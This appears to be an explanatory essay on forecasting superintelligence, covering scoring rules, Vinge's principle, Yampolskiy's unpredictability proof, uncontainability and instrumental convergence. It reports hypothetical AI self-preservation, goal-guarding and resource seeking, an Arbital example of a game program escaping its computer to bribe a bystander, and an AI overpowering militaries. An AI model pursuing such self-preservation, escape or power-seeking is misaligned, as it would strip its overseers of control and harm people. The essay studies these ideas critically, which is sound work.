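# Predicting the future of superintelligence, and whether a superintelligence could predict its own

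## The questions, and how a forecast is judged

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), described an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant, and can do the calculations. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI far more capable than people, is the closest thing to Laplace's intelligence that anyone has proposed building. How close could it come? People would like to know in advance what a world with such a system would be like. The system would also have to forecast that world, including itself.

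Laplace took his confidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and he predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and he predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted this a success. He concluded that natural law fixes the path of a single molecule of air as firmly as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between the two comes from our ignorance. Still, he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had imagined.

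### What a superintelligence would be

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its hypothetical example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not qualify because it only plays the board game Go, although it plays better than any person.

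Other writers define superintelligence differently. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on whether machines could be legal persons, requires only an intellect that outstrips humans in almost all meaningful fields of activity. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, allow the machine any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power that the physical laws of our universe permit. This extreme definition is useful in arguments because if that machine cannot predict something, nothing weaker can either. For most purposes, an intermediate definition is enough: a superintelligence is an AI system that is far more capable than any human or large human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks, but is still bound by physical law.

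No such system exists. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes superintelligence as hypothetical and notes that no agreed technical threshold would mark its arrival. The article responded to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had just written that superintelligence "is arriving". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang thinks models no longer lack intelligence, and that the remaining gaps are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He may be right, but this is a prediction from an executive with a stake in the outcome.

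The phrase also has a different, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old statutory one, so software can now be called super intelligence without any change in what it can do.

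Even the theoretical ideal of machine intelligence falls short of Laplace's intelligence, for which nothing is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues describe this ideal, a mathematical agent called AIXI, which treats every computable world as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start and revises the weights as observations come in. Averaged over all those worlds, with simpler ones counting for more, no other agent does better, and no other method of prediction accumulates less error. But AIXI starts out ignorant and makes mistakes as it learns, whereas Laplace's intelligence is given the facts. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it.

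### Four questions

"Can anyone predict superintelligence?" runs together several questions, and they may have different answers:

- What can people foresee about a superintelligence?
- What could a superintelligence foresee about the world?
- What could it foresee about itself?
- Would its forecasts of its own future be better than the forecasts people make of it?

Forecasters start with measured trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If the true rate is fivefold, the increase would be about ten million times, a thousand times less. Because errors in the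 yearly rate compound this way, they warn that a median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers. These estimates also cover only computing power. It is harder to predict what the extra computing power would produce, and what a system made with it would then choose to do.

How much a superintelligence could foresee depends partly on how predictable the world is. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for any predictor, though they do not claim to have proved it. If so, a superintelligence that lives among people is partly unpredictable too, however clever it is.

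A superintelligence forecasting its own future is part of what it has to forecast. This is a problem for AIXI, for example, which in its original form considers only computable worlds. AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot include itself in any world it considers. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this.

A superintelligence could forecast the weather, markets and elections far better than people do and still be poor at forecasting itself, because the more capable it becomes, the more there is to forecast. Even then, it could forecast itself better than people could. To settle the last question, people and the superintelligence would have to answer the same forecasting questions on the same date and have their answers scored the same way.

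### Scoring

A forecast is a probability given to a stated outcome before anyone knows the result, such as "There is a 70% chance that this bill passes by 31 December." "AI will transform society" is not a forecast, because nobody could say when it had turned out true or false. A predictor is any person, group or machine that makes forecasts.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a bill a 0.7 probability of passing scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. Someone who answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a convenient baseline for knowing nothing about such questions.

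It is tempting to suppose that a perfect predictor would score zero. Suppose, however, that an event has a true chance *q* of happening, and the forecast is *p*. With chance *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With chance 1 − *q* it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplied out, this becomes q − 2pq + p². Adding and subtracting q² rearranges it into

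q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the predictor's own error, which the predictor can remove by setting *p* equal to *q*. The first term does not contain *p*, so no forecast can bring the score below it.

Take *q* = 0.7. The person who shrugs and says 0.5 expects to score 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. The perfect predictor says 0.7 and still expects to score 0.21. All the skill in the universe gains 0.04 on this question. Overconfidence can easily throw that away: a forecast of 0.9 also scores 0.25 on average, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30, which is worse than the shrug. How much room there is above the know-nothing guess depends on the event:

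| True chance *q* | Expected score of a 0.5 guess | Floor, q(1 − q) | Most that skill can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

A superintelligence can predict a fair coin toss no better than a child can, but it can do far better than the child on an event that is nearly certain to anyone who knows enough.

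Luck also affects scores. When *q* is 0.7, the event fails to happen three times in ten, and each time it fails the perfect predictor scores 0.49 and does worse than the person who said 0.5. It takes about 84 independent questions like this before the perfect predictor's expected lead of 0.04 amounts to two standard errors, a common rough test for telling skill from luck. The first superintelligence will arrive at most once, so a single forecast of its date, right or wrong, is weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than a long record on other questions.

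Calibration is a separate quality. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated predictor calls 70% likely happen. Calibration is worth having, but a predictor can achieve it without telling likelier events from less likely ones. For example, if fifty events each have a true chance of 0.9 and another fifty have a true chance of 0.5, about seventy of the hundred will happen. A predictor that can't tell the two groups apart and gives every event 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives 0.9 to the likelier fifty and 0.5 to the rest. The second predictor has the better expected Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21 (lower is better).

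### Ignorance that information can cure, and ignorance that it cannot

In that example, the predictor who could not tell the events apart could have concluded that 0.21 was the floor. It was the floor given that predictor's information, but it was lower for anyone who could tell the events apart. A true chance always depends on some body of information, and the dispute with Laplace is about how far the floor falls as that information improves.

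He illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows nothing more would give a probability of one third that a ball drawn from C will be black. Someone who also knows that A holds white balls would say one half, and someone who knows that both A and B do would be certain. The urns are the same in each case, so the probabilities differ only because the people know different things.

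A person who has looked in no urn expects a Brier score of 0.22. Looking in A lowers the expected score to 0.17 on average. If A is black, C must be white and the score is 0, but if A is white, the person is left with even odds and a score of 0.25. Learning something true can therefore leave a person less sure, though on average it helps. Looking in both A and B lowers the score to 0. This kind of uncertainty comes only from ignorance, and a predictor with better access to the facts can remove all of it.

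Laplace claimed, in effect, that the whole universe is made of urns, so that every *q* is really 0 or 1 and every floor is zero for an intelligence that has looked everywhere. Irreducible uncertainty is what remains after a predictor has used all obtainable information perfectly. The word "obtainable" matters because one can grant that every event has a sufficient cause and still deny that any machine inside the universe could learn the causes exactly. Heninger and Johnson reply to Laplace in this way, without arguing about determinism. They point out that instruments have finite precision and that scientists should trust a theory only where they have tested it. Numerical methods also introduce errors, and outside forces disturb any system that a model treats as isolated. Better equipment can reduce some of this uncertainty. Other sources, such as quantum effects, set a limit that no equipment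 can remove, and in chaotic systems even tiny errors grow until they overwhelm the forecast.

Genewein and colleagues, who write that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, add that time is also a limit. When no computer can simulate a living body or an economy precisely enough, an experiment on it has to run at the speed of the physical world, so a superintelligence could find out less by a given deadline than it could eventually. They also concede that such general limits do not easily show whether a particular feat is possible. Similarly, knowing that some forecasting error is unavoidable does not tell us how much is unavoidable for a given question.

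People observe only what happened, not *q* itself. A predictor that scores 0.21 year after year may have reached the lowest achievable score, or it may have overlooked information that would improve its forecasts. If another predictor scored lower on the same questions, that would prove that some of the uncertainty was ignorance. But the lack of a better predictor is only weak evidence that none is possible, so human failure to forecast something is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too.

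All of this assumes that somebody has stated the outcome. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can work them out from experience, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for any odds. Uncertainty is called radical when nobody can list the possible outcomes, or when nobody can give them well-founded probabilities. With the urns, it would mean not knowing how many urns there are, or whether they contain balls.

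A forecast can be scored only if the forecaster has the concepts needed to understand the question. A reader of Laplace in 1814 could have bet on the return of a comet. But he had no concept of a computer program, so he could not have bet on whether an AI system would move a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent results.

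Forecasts of superintelligence involve both situations. Only one of the routes to it that Genewein and colleagues consider, the continued scaling of computing power, data and models, has a historical record to which a forecaster can fit a curve. They write that there is no historical precedent to fit for AI systems that improve AI systems. People still make numerical forecasts for that second route, but these rest on judgement about a process that nobody has seen from start to finish. A superintelligence might be able to list outcomes that people have no words for yet, and so give ordinary odds to some of what is radically uncertain for them, but it would find its own later discoveries harder to list.

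## Why a smarter mind's choices cannot be foreseen in detail

One of the main arguments about what people can foresee began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, published the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an online reference entry, reprints Vinge's account. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise or senile.

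Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the problem to the real future. He expected people to have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first. They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached something unknowable only decades ahead.

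Vinge admitted that he could describe what would come afterwards only by analogy. One analogy separates two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind is better in some deeper way, as a human mind is better than a dog's. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. A person with enough time could follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind, but it is much less clear that a person could ever follow that of a strongly superhuman one.

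He put the claim more modestly in an email discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), writing that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He ranked several scenarios by likelihood but called it foolish to bet on them. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the singularity now seemed to mean only that big changes would come.

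In the same discussion, Hal Finney questioned the comparison with animals. Butterflies understand nothing about people, but they avoid large animals, and because some people do try to catch butterflies, this instinct amounts to a correct prediction. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people. So people might predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own. This seems right within limits, but insects acquired their instincts through enormous numbers of deaths over millions of years, and those instincts did not prepare them for insecticide.

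### The argument from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rephrased Vinge's remark as the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. Authors can cheat a little by planting a useful object in an earlier chapter, choosing only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so speed is easier to fake than depth. Forecasters can't use these tricks because they don't control the world the way an author controls a story.

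The non-fiction version, Vinge's principle, is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This statement of it comes from *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

The usual argument that a smarter mind's choices cannot be foreseen in detail uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play those moves yourself and do at least as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict its moves that well. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves unaided when they made it a better player than themselves. An agent that designs a smarter successor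 is in the same position, because it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict every move by working through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who managed one position a second without sleeping would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its work. The reader suspected that Deep Blue might be faster than people without being more intelligent, but the prediction would come too late either way. With a copy of the program and a fast enough computer, a person could predict the moves in time, but the person and the computer together would then also play as well as Deep Blue. The principle applies to predictors without that kind of help.

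### Why the result is easier to foresee than the moves

Chess players have ratings on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 800 points, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and the expected score is 1/1.01, about 0.99. That could mean 98 wins and 2 draws in a hundred games.

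| Rating gap *D* | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1200 | 0.999 |

An onlooker who knows only two chess players' ratings can forecast the result of a very uneven match almost perfectly. As the stronger player improves, the onlooker becomes surer of the result but less sure of the next move. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about Stockfish 17, a modern chess program, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

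It can seem paradoxical that an onlooker can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will win without predicting its moves, because the result of a game follows entirely from the moves. But the onlooker could write down a probability for each of Stockfish's legal moves on every turn, and a second machine could pick its moves at random using those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move would then be the same for both machines on any given turn. Yet against a competent human player, the onlooker should bet on Stockfish and against the random machine.

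The bets differ because the onlooker cannot tell where each move leads. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, most of which neither people nor even Stockfish have worked out, and that a better player has worked out more of it. A strange move by Stockfish probably relies on something the onlooker missed, while a strange move by the random machine is probably bad.

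Confidence in the result, however, depends on ratings that players earn over many games in which both sides start with equal pieces. Nobody has a rating for a superintelligence against humanity, and the two sides would not start level. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a hypothetical Go program strong enough to beat the best human player even after giving the human a two-stone advantage. It also suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined military forces if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. People can test the Go claim by playing matches, but the Elo formula can't give odds for the military claim, even if that claim is true.

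### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

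1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition in line 1 is false.

Line 1 has to mean all of the superintelligence's decisions, because a few correct predictions would not lead to line 2. A beginner may be certain that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen and still have no idea how to play the rest of the game. Even someone who could guess each move with probability 0.9 would have only a 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, chance of getting forty moves in a row right, if the guesses were independent. So the proof can establish at most that every person would get at least one decision wrong, not that people would get most decisions wrong,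 or the important ones.

I find line 3 the weakest step.

A person can know what a superintelligence will decide without being clever, for instance because it has announced its plans and keeps to them. Similarly, someone who plays a chess program's moves by reading them off a screen wins as many games as the program does, but few would call the two equally intelligent. The Arbital version avoids this problem by specifying that the predictor has no help from a machine.

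Line 4 compares the person and the superintelligence overall, so the contradiction need not arise in a domain where people already play perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The person may still fail to predict the perfect player's exact moves, regardless of any difference in intelligence, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw under perfect play and the player might choose any of them.

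Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical forecasts that do better than chance. His proof would rule out a perfect Brier score of zero on every question about a superintelligence's specific actions, but it puts no other limit on how good the score could be.

He proposes to measure unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", which is how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. This measure distinguishes intelligence from noise. Nobody can predict the toss of a coin known to be fair, but the result doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the coin. A brilliant chess move, however, can change the observer's whole view of a position. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he offers no measurements to support this.

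The proof does not support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. People cannot name Stockfish's next move, but they can be confident that it will be legal, because the program considers only legal moves. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot tell which option a system will choose may still know something true of all the options. The proof does not answer the hard question of whether anyone could build a superintelligence whose options were all safe.

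### Solutions that nobody would recognise

Someone watching a chess match can list the legal moves, but outside games people often can't list an agent's options. Arbital uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. The usual example is a smarter agent, but a less capable one can also surprise people by searching possibilities that they find hard to explore. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour involve less capable agents of this kind, so a surprise is not by itself evidence of superior intelligence.

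How much a smarter mind can surprise us depends on the domain. Arbital calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can explore all of it. A problem is also not rich if its only good solution is too well hidden to find with any available amount of computing power, since a superintelligence might do no better on it than a person.

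Strong uncontainability arises when people don't know all the rules. If you asked someone in the eleventh century how to cool a house, they might suggest running river water through it. If you then showed them the design of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a better answer. *Strong uncontainability* explains that they would first have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. In chess, by contrast, a sceptic can check a surprising move by playing out the game, since both players know the rules.

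Predicting a smarter mind's choices in detail involves radical uncertainty. Someone in the eleventh century could not have listed air conditioning among the possible ways to cool a room, and would have given it a very low probability if someone else had suggested it.

People today may not know enough of the rules to be in a better position. Some domains remain poorly understood. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. History also gives reason for doubt. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were human, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have found all the true laws of the universe.

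But some domains do seem well understood. Chemists have good reason to think that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence against some undiscovered powers, such as easy faster-than-light travel, which would make that absence harder to explain.

The historical comparison mixes up intelligence with accumulated knowledge, though it is still suggestive. A bright person from the eleventh century could have learned how an air conditioner works, but a chimpanzee could not. It is an open question whether people could understand a superintelligence's methods once someone explained them, or would be in the chimpanzee's position. If they could understand, the superintelligence could teach its forecasters; otherwise, the forecasters would have to judge it by its results.

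A complete list of a player's options must include everything it could do outside the game, even when the game is as simple as tic-tac-toe. A program playing tic-tac-toe runs on a real computer. In a far-fetched example from Arbital, the program uses the computer's transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

### What if the goal is unknown?

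The chess forecast also depends on knowing that Stockfish plays to win. Suppose that someone has secretly tossed a coin to decide whether the program will play to win or to lose, and that it is equally good at both. With a rating gap of 800 points, its expected score is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

which is the same as for two equally matched players. Making the program stronger doesn't help. Its expected score stays at 0.5 however large the gap becomes, because greater skill makes it better at reaching either goal.

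In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that forecasts of advanced AI face this problem. It is tempting to say that nobody needs to predict what a system will do as long as its goals are known. They reply that this assumes the very thing in doubt, and they consider three accounts of what a system's "utility function", a formal description of its goals, might be:

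- It might be a summary of what the system tends to do, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. In that case, people would have to predict the behaviour before they could know the goal.
- The system might acquire its goals during training. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze might really have learned to like red ground. If somebody then let it out with a supply of red paint, it might paint everything red.
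- Engineers might write the goals directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this would solve the problem, but they call it a technological fantasy, because developers train the most promising systems instead of programming goals into them.

The robot is the most worrying case for a forecaster because both versions behave the same way in the maze until the circumstances change. In a chess match, by contrast, an onlooker would soon notice if Stockfish were giving its pieces away.

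Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general charge of unpredictability by saying that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This is compatible with the objection, because their claim is about how reliably an AI would reach its goal, while Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how anyone would find out what the goal was. On its own, the Stockfish comparison supports only the conditional forecast that an AI with a certain goal will probably achieve it, if the AI is capable enough and the goal is achievable.

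People could try to fill the gap in two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that people could predict the broad shape of the future by working out what its most influential people would value when they created the first superintelligence. This works only if the creators succeed in giving the system their values, and the robot example casts doubt on that. The other approach is to look for behaviour that many different goals would produce. Yampolskiy thinks all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, people could predict some behaviour without knowing an agent's final goal.

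### Do intelligence and predictability trade off?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make the broader claim that a system can gain intelligence only by becoming less predictable. They argue that intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, and that a more intelligent system uses better methods of prediction, which makes the system itself harder to predict. If a simpler system could easily predict it, it would not be so intelligent after all.

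They support this with an argument about deliberation, which means weighing reasons before deciding. They claim that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before going through it. Suppose we could use a fairly simple procedure to determine with certainty whether an AI would ever act harmfully. A sufficiently intelligent AI could run the procedure on itself, and would then know the result of its deliberation in advance. Since that is impossible, no such procedure can exist.

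The argument offers no proof of its first premise and relies on the premise's intuitive appeal. The premise doesn't make deliberation mysterious. An outside observer who knew enough about your brain might be able to predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the calculation would take far more work than the choice. In some cases, the premise seems too strong. For example, a chess program can be certain before it starts calculating that its move will be legal. The argument therefore applies only where deliberation could lead to either answer.

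The more important limit is that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument applies only to predictions made with certainty, not to probabilistic forecasts. They concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. One of them, for example, can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They still want any probabilistic forecast to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

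They also cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result which they read as showing that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. On that reading, a machine able to control a superintelligence would be about as complex as the superintelligence and just as hard to predict. But the argument is about control, and forecasting an outcome can require much less. The onlooker at the chess match knows only Stockfish's rating and goal, and still forecasts the result very well.

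Greater ability makes behaviour easier to predict when the forecaster knows the right answer, and harder when the forecaster doesn't. If a weak student and a strong one each multiply 17 by 23, the strong student's answer is easier to predict, because it will almost certainly be 391. Both effects can occur at once, as in chess, where an onlooker knows what a successful result looks like but not which moves will produce it.

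Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the behaviour of systems more intelligent than us lies behind "an epistemic event horizon", and they decline to give a probability that such systems will cause a catastrophe. But they also write that their argument makes a catastrophe more likely, which is a rough forecast.

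## What can be inferred from physical limits and likely goals

Forecasting by constraint means ruling out some futures without predicting which one will occur. For example, the nearest star beyond the sun is just over four light years away, so a probe that leaves in 2060 will not reach it before 2064. The forecaster doesn't need to know who sends the probe, why they send it or how it works. If known physics is right, the forecast is nearly certain even if a superintelligence builds the probe.

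### Physical limits

The speed of light also limits the machine. A signal between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 42 milliseconds, even on a straight line through the planet. A processor that runs a billion steps a second completes 42 million in that time. A superintelligence spread across the planet would therefore have to work in partly independent pieces, each using slightly outdated information about the others.

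Thermodynamics limits energy. No machine can create it, and an engine that turns heat into work can convert at most a fraction 1 − C/H of the heat, where H and C are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. At 900 K and 300 K, that is two thirds. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer extended this kind of reasoning to computing. Erasing a bit merges two possible states of a memory into one, and the lost difference has to turn up in the surroundings as heat. The least possible heat is

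E = kT ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt power plant supplies 10⁹ joules a second, so a computer running on it at that temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

The ceiling is firm for a computer that erases bits at a given temperature. A colder computer could erase more bits with the same energy, although cooling it takes energy too unless its surroundings are already cold. A computer that avoided erasing bits, which is possible in principle, would not be subject to the ceiling at all. Today's computers use far more energy per bit than the physical minimum, so other constraints limit them. A forecaster can infer almost nothing about behaviour from the ceiling, because it is the same whether the gigawatt runs a machine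 that looks for cures, calculates digits of pi or plans a war.

Physical limits are more useful for judging trends. Genewein and colleagues explain that if AI systems speed up AI research, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, the quantity then becomes infinite on a finite date. Physical limits rule that out, and friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then, but nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

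Ordinary exponential growth has to stop too, and even a rough estimate of the ceiling helps show how long it can last. The same group estimates that cheaper hardware and rising investment together multiply computing power by 3.75 each year. At that rate, a ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the latest possible end of the trend by only about five years. The trend could end much sooner, for instance if investors ran out of money.

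### Three routes to predicting what it will want

Since physics permits so many futures, a forecaster also needs some idea of the system's goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways to get one:

- **Design.** If the builders can make the system stably pursue a goal of their choosing, people can forecast that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If the builders copy a human brain in enough detail to run it as software, the copy may keep that person's motives. Copying errors or later enhancements could corrupt them.
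- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some means are useful for almost any final goal, so people may be able to predict the means without knowing the goal.

Predicting a system's behavior from its design can fail without the builders noticing, as with the robot that may have learned to like red ground. Predicting it from inheritance applies to systems built from a human brain, and nobody has built one yet. The remaining route is to work out which means would serve the system's goals. This matters most to someone who knows little about the system, and it becomes more reliable as the system gets smarter, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means serve its goals.

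Bostrom needs this third route because of the orthogonality thesis, his claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible and does not address how likely developers are to build such a system.

### Instrumental convergence, premise by premise

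Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and would acquire resources and use them efficiently, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people file tax returns because it serves their goals, without having a drive to do it.

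Bostrom's own list has five means, and he gives exceptions to each:

| Means | Why it serves many goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Copies of the agent can do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will pursue the goal only if it still has it | Others will make deals only if it adopts a goal they trust |
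| Thinking better | It makes better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful in almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or the agent cannot use them cheaply |

The sea squirt is an exception to the third row. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

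Agents with very different goals could all use more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use further resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had nothing better to do. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend it. With self-copying probes, an agent would only have to launch the first and could then spread through much of the observable universe. Bostrom therefore expects a superintelligence without rivals to expand in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. This forecast is unusually specific for an agent with unknown goals, but it depends on mature technology, probes that take few resources to launch, and the absence of rivals. Bostrom adds that the agent's specific actions would remain hard to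 predict.

Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. The system has final goals that concern the future, and it chooses actions that serve them.
2. Certain means would improve its chances of achieving most such goals.
3. It recognises this.
4. The means are worth their costs and risks, compared with its other options.
5. It will therefore pursue them.

Step 1 excludes systems that have no goals in this sense. Step 2 is fairly easy to accept, and step 3 becomes a safer assumption as intelligence rises. Most of the philosophical criticism concerns step 4, which Bostrom's short statement of the thesis leaves out.

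Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses money as an example. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent usually has several goals. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Those who predict catastrophe need the still stronger claim that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

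### What happens if the goals are random?

Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose desires nobody knows. He represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, choosing the numbers at random without favouring any outcome. He then proves that in a single decision between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing.

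With more options, Sia leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. If an action has one certain result, its value to Sia could be very high or very low. If it has four equally likely results, good and bad ones tend to cancel out, and under Gallow's assumptions its value varies only half as much. Sia's favourite option is therefore more likely to be one with a predictable result. The effect is small in his example of three options, which Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing.

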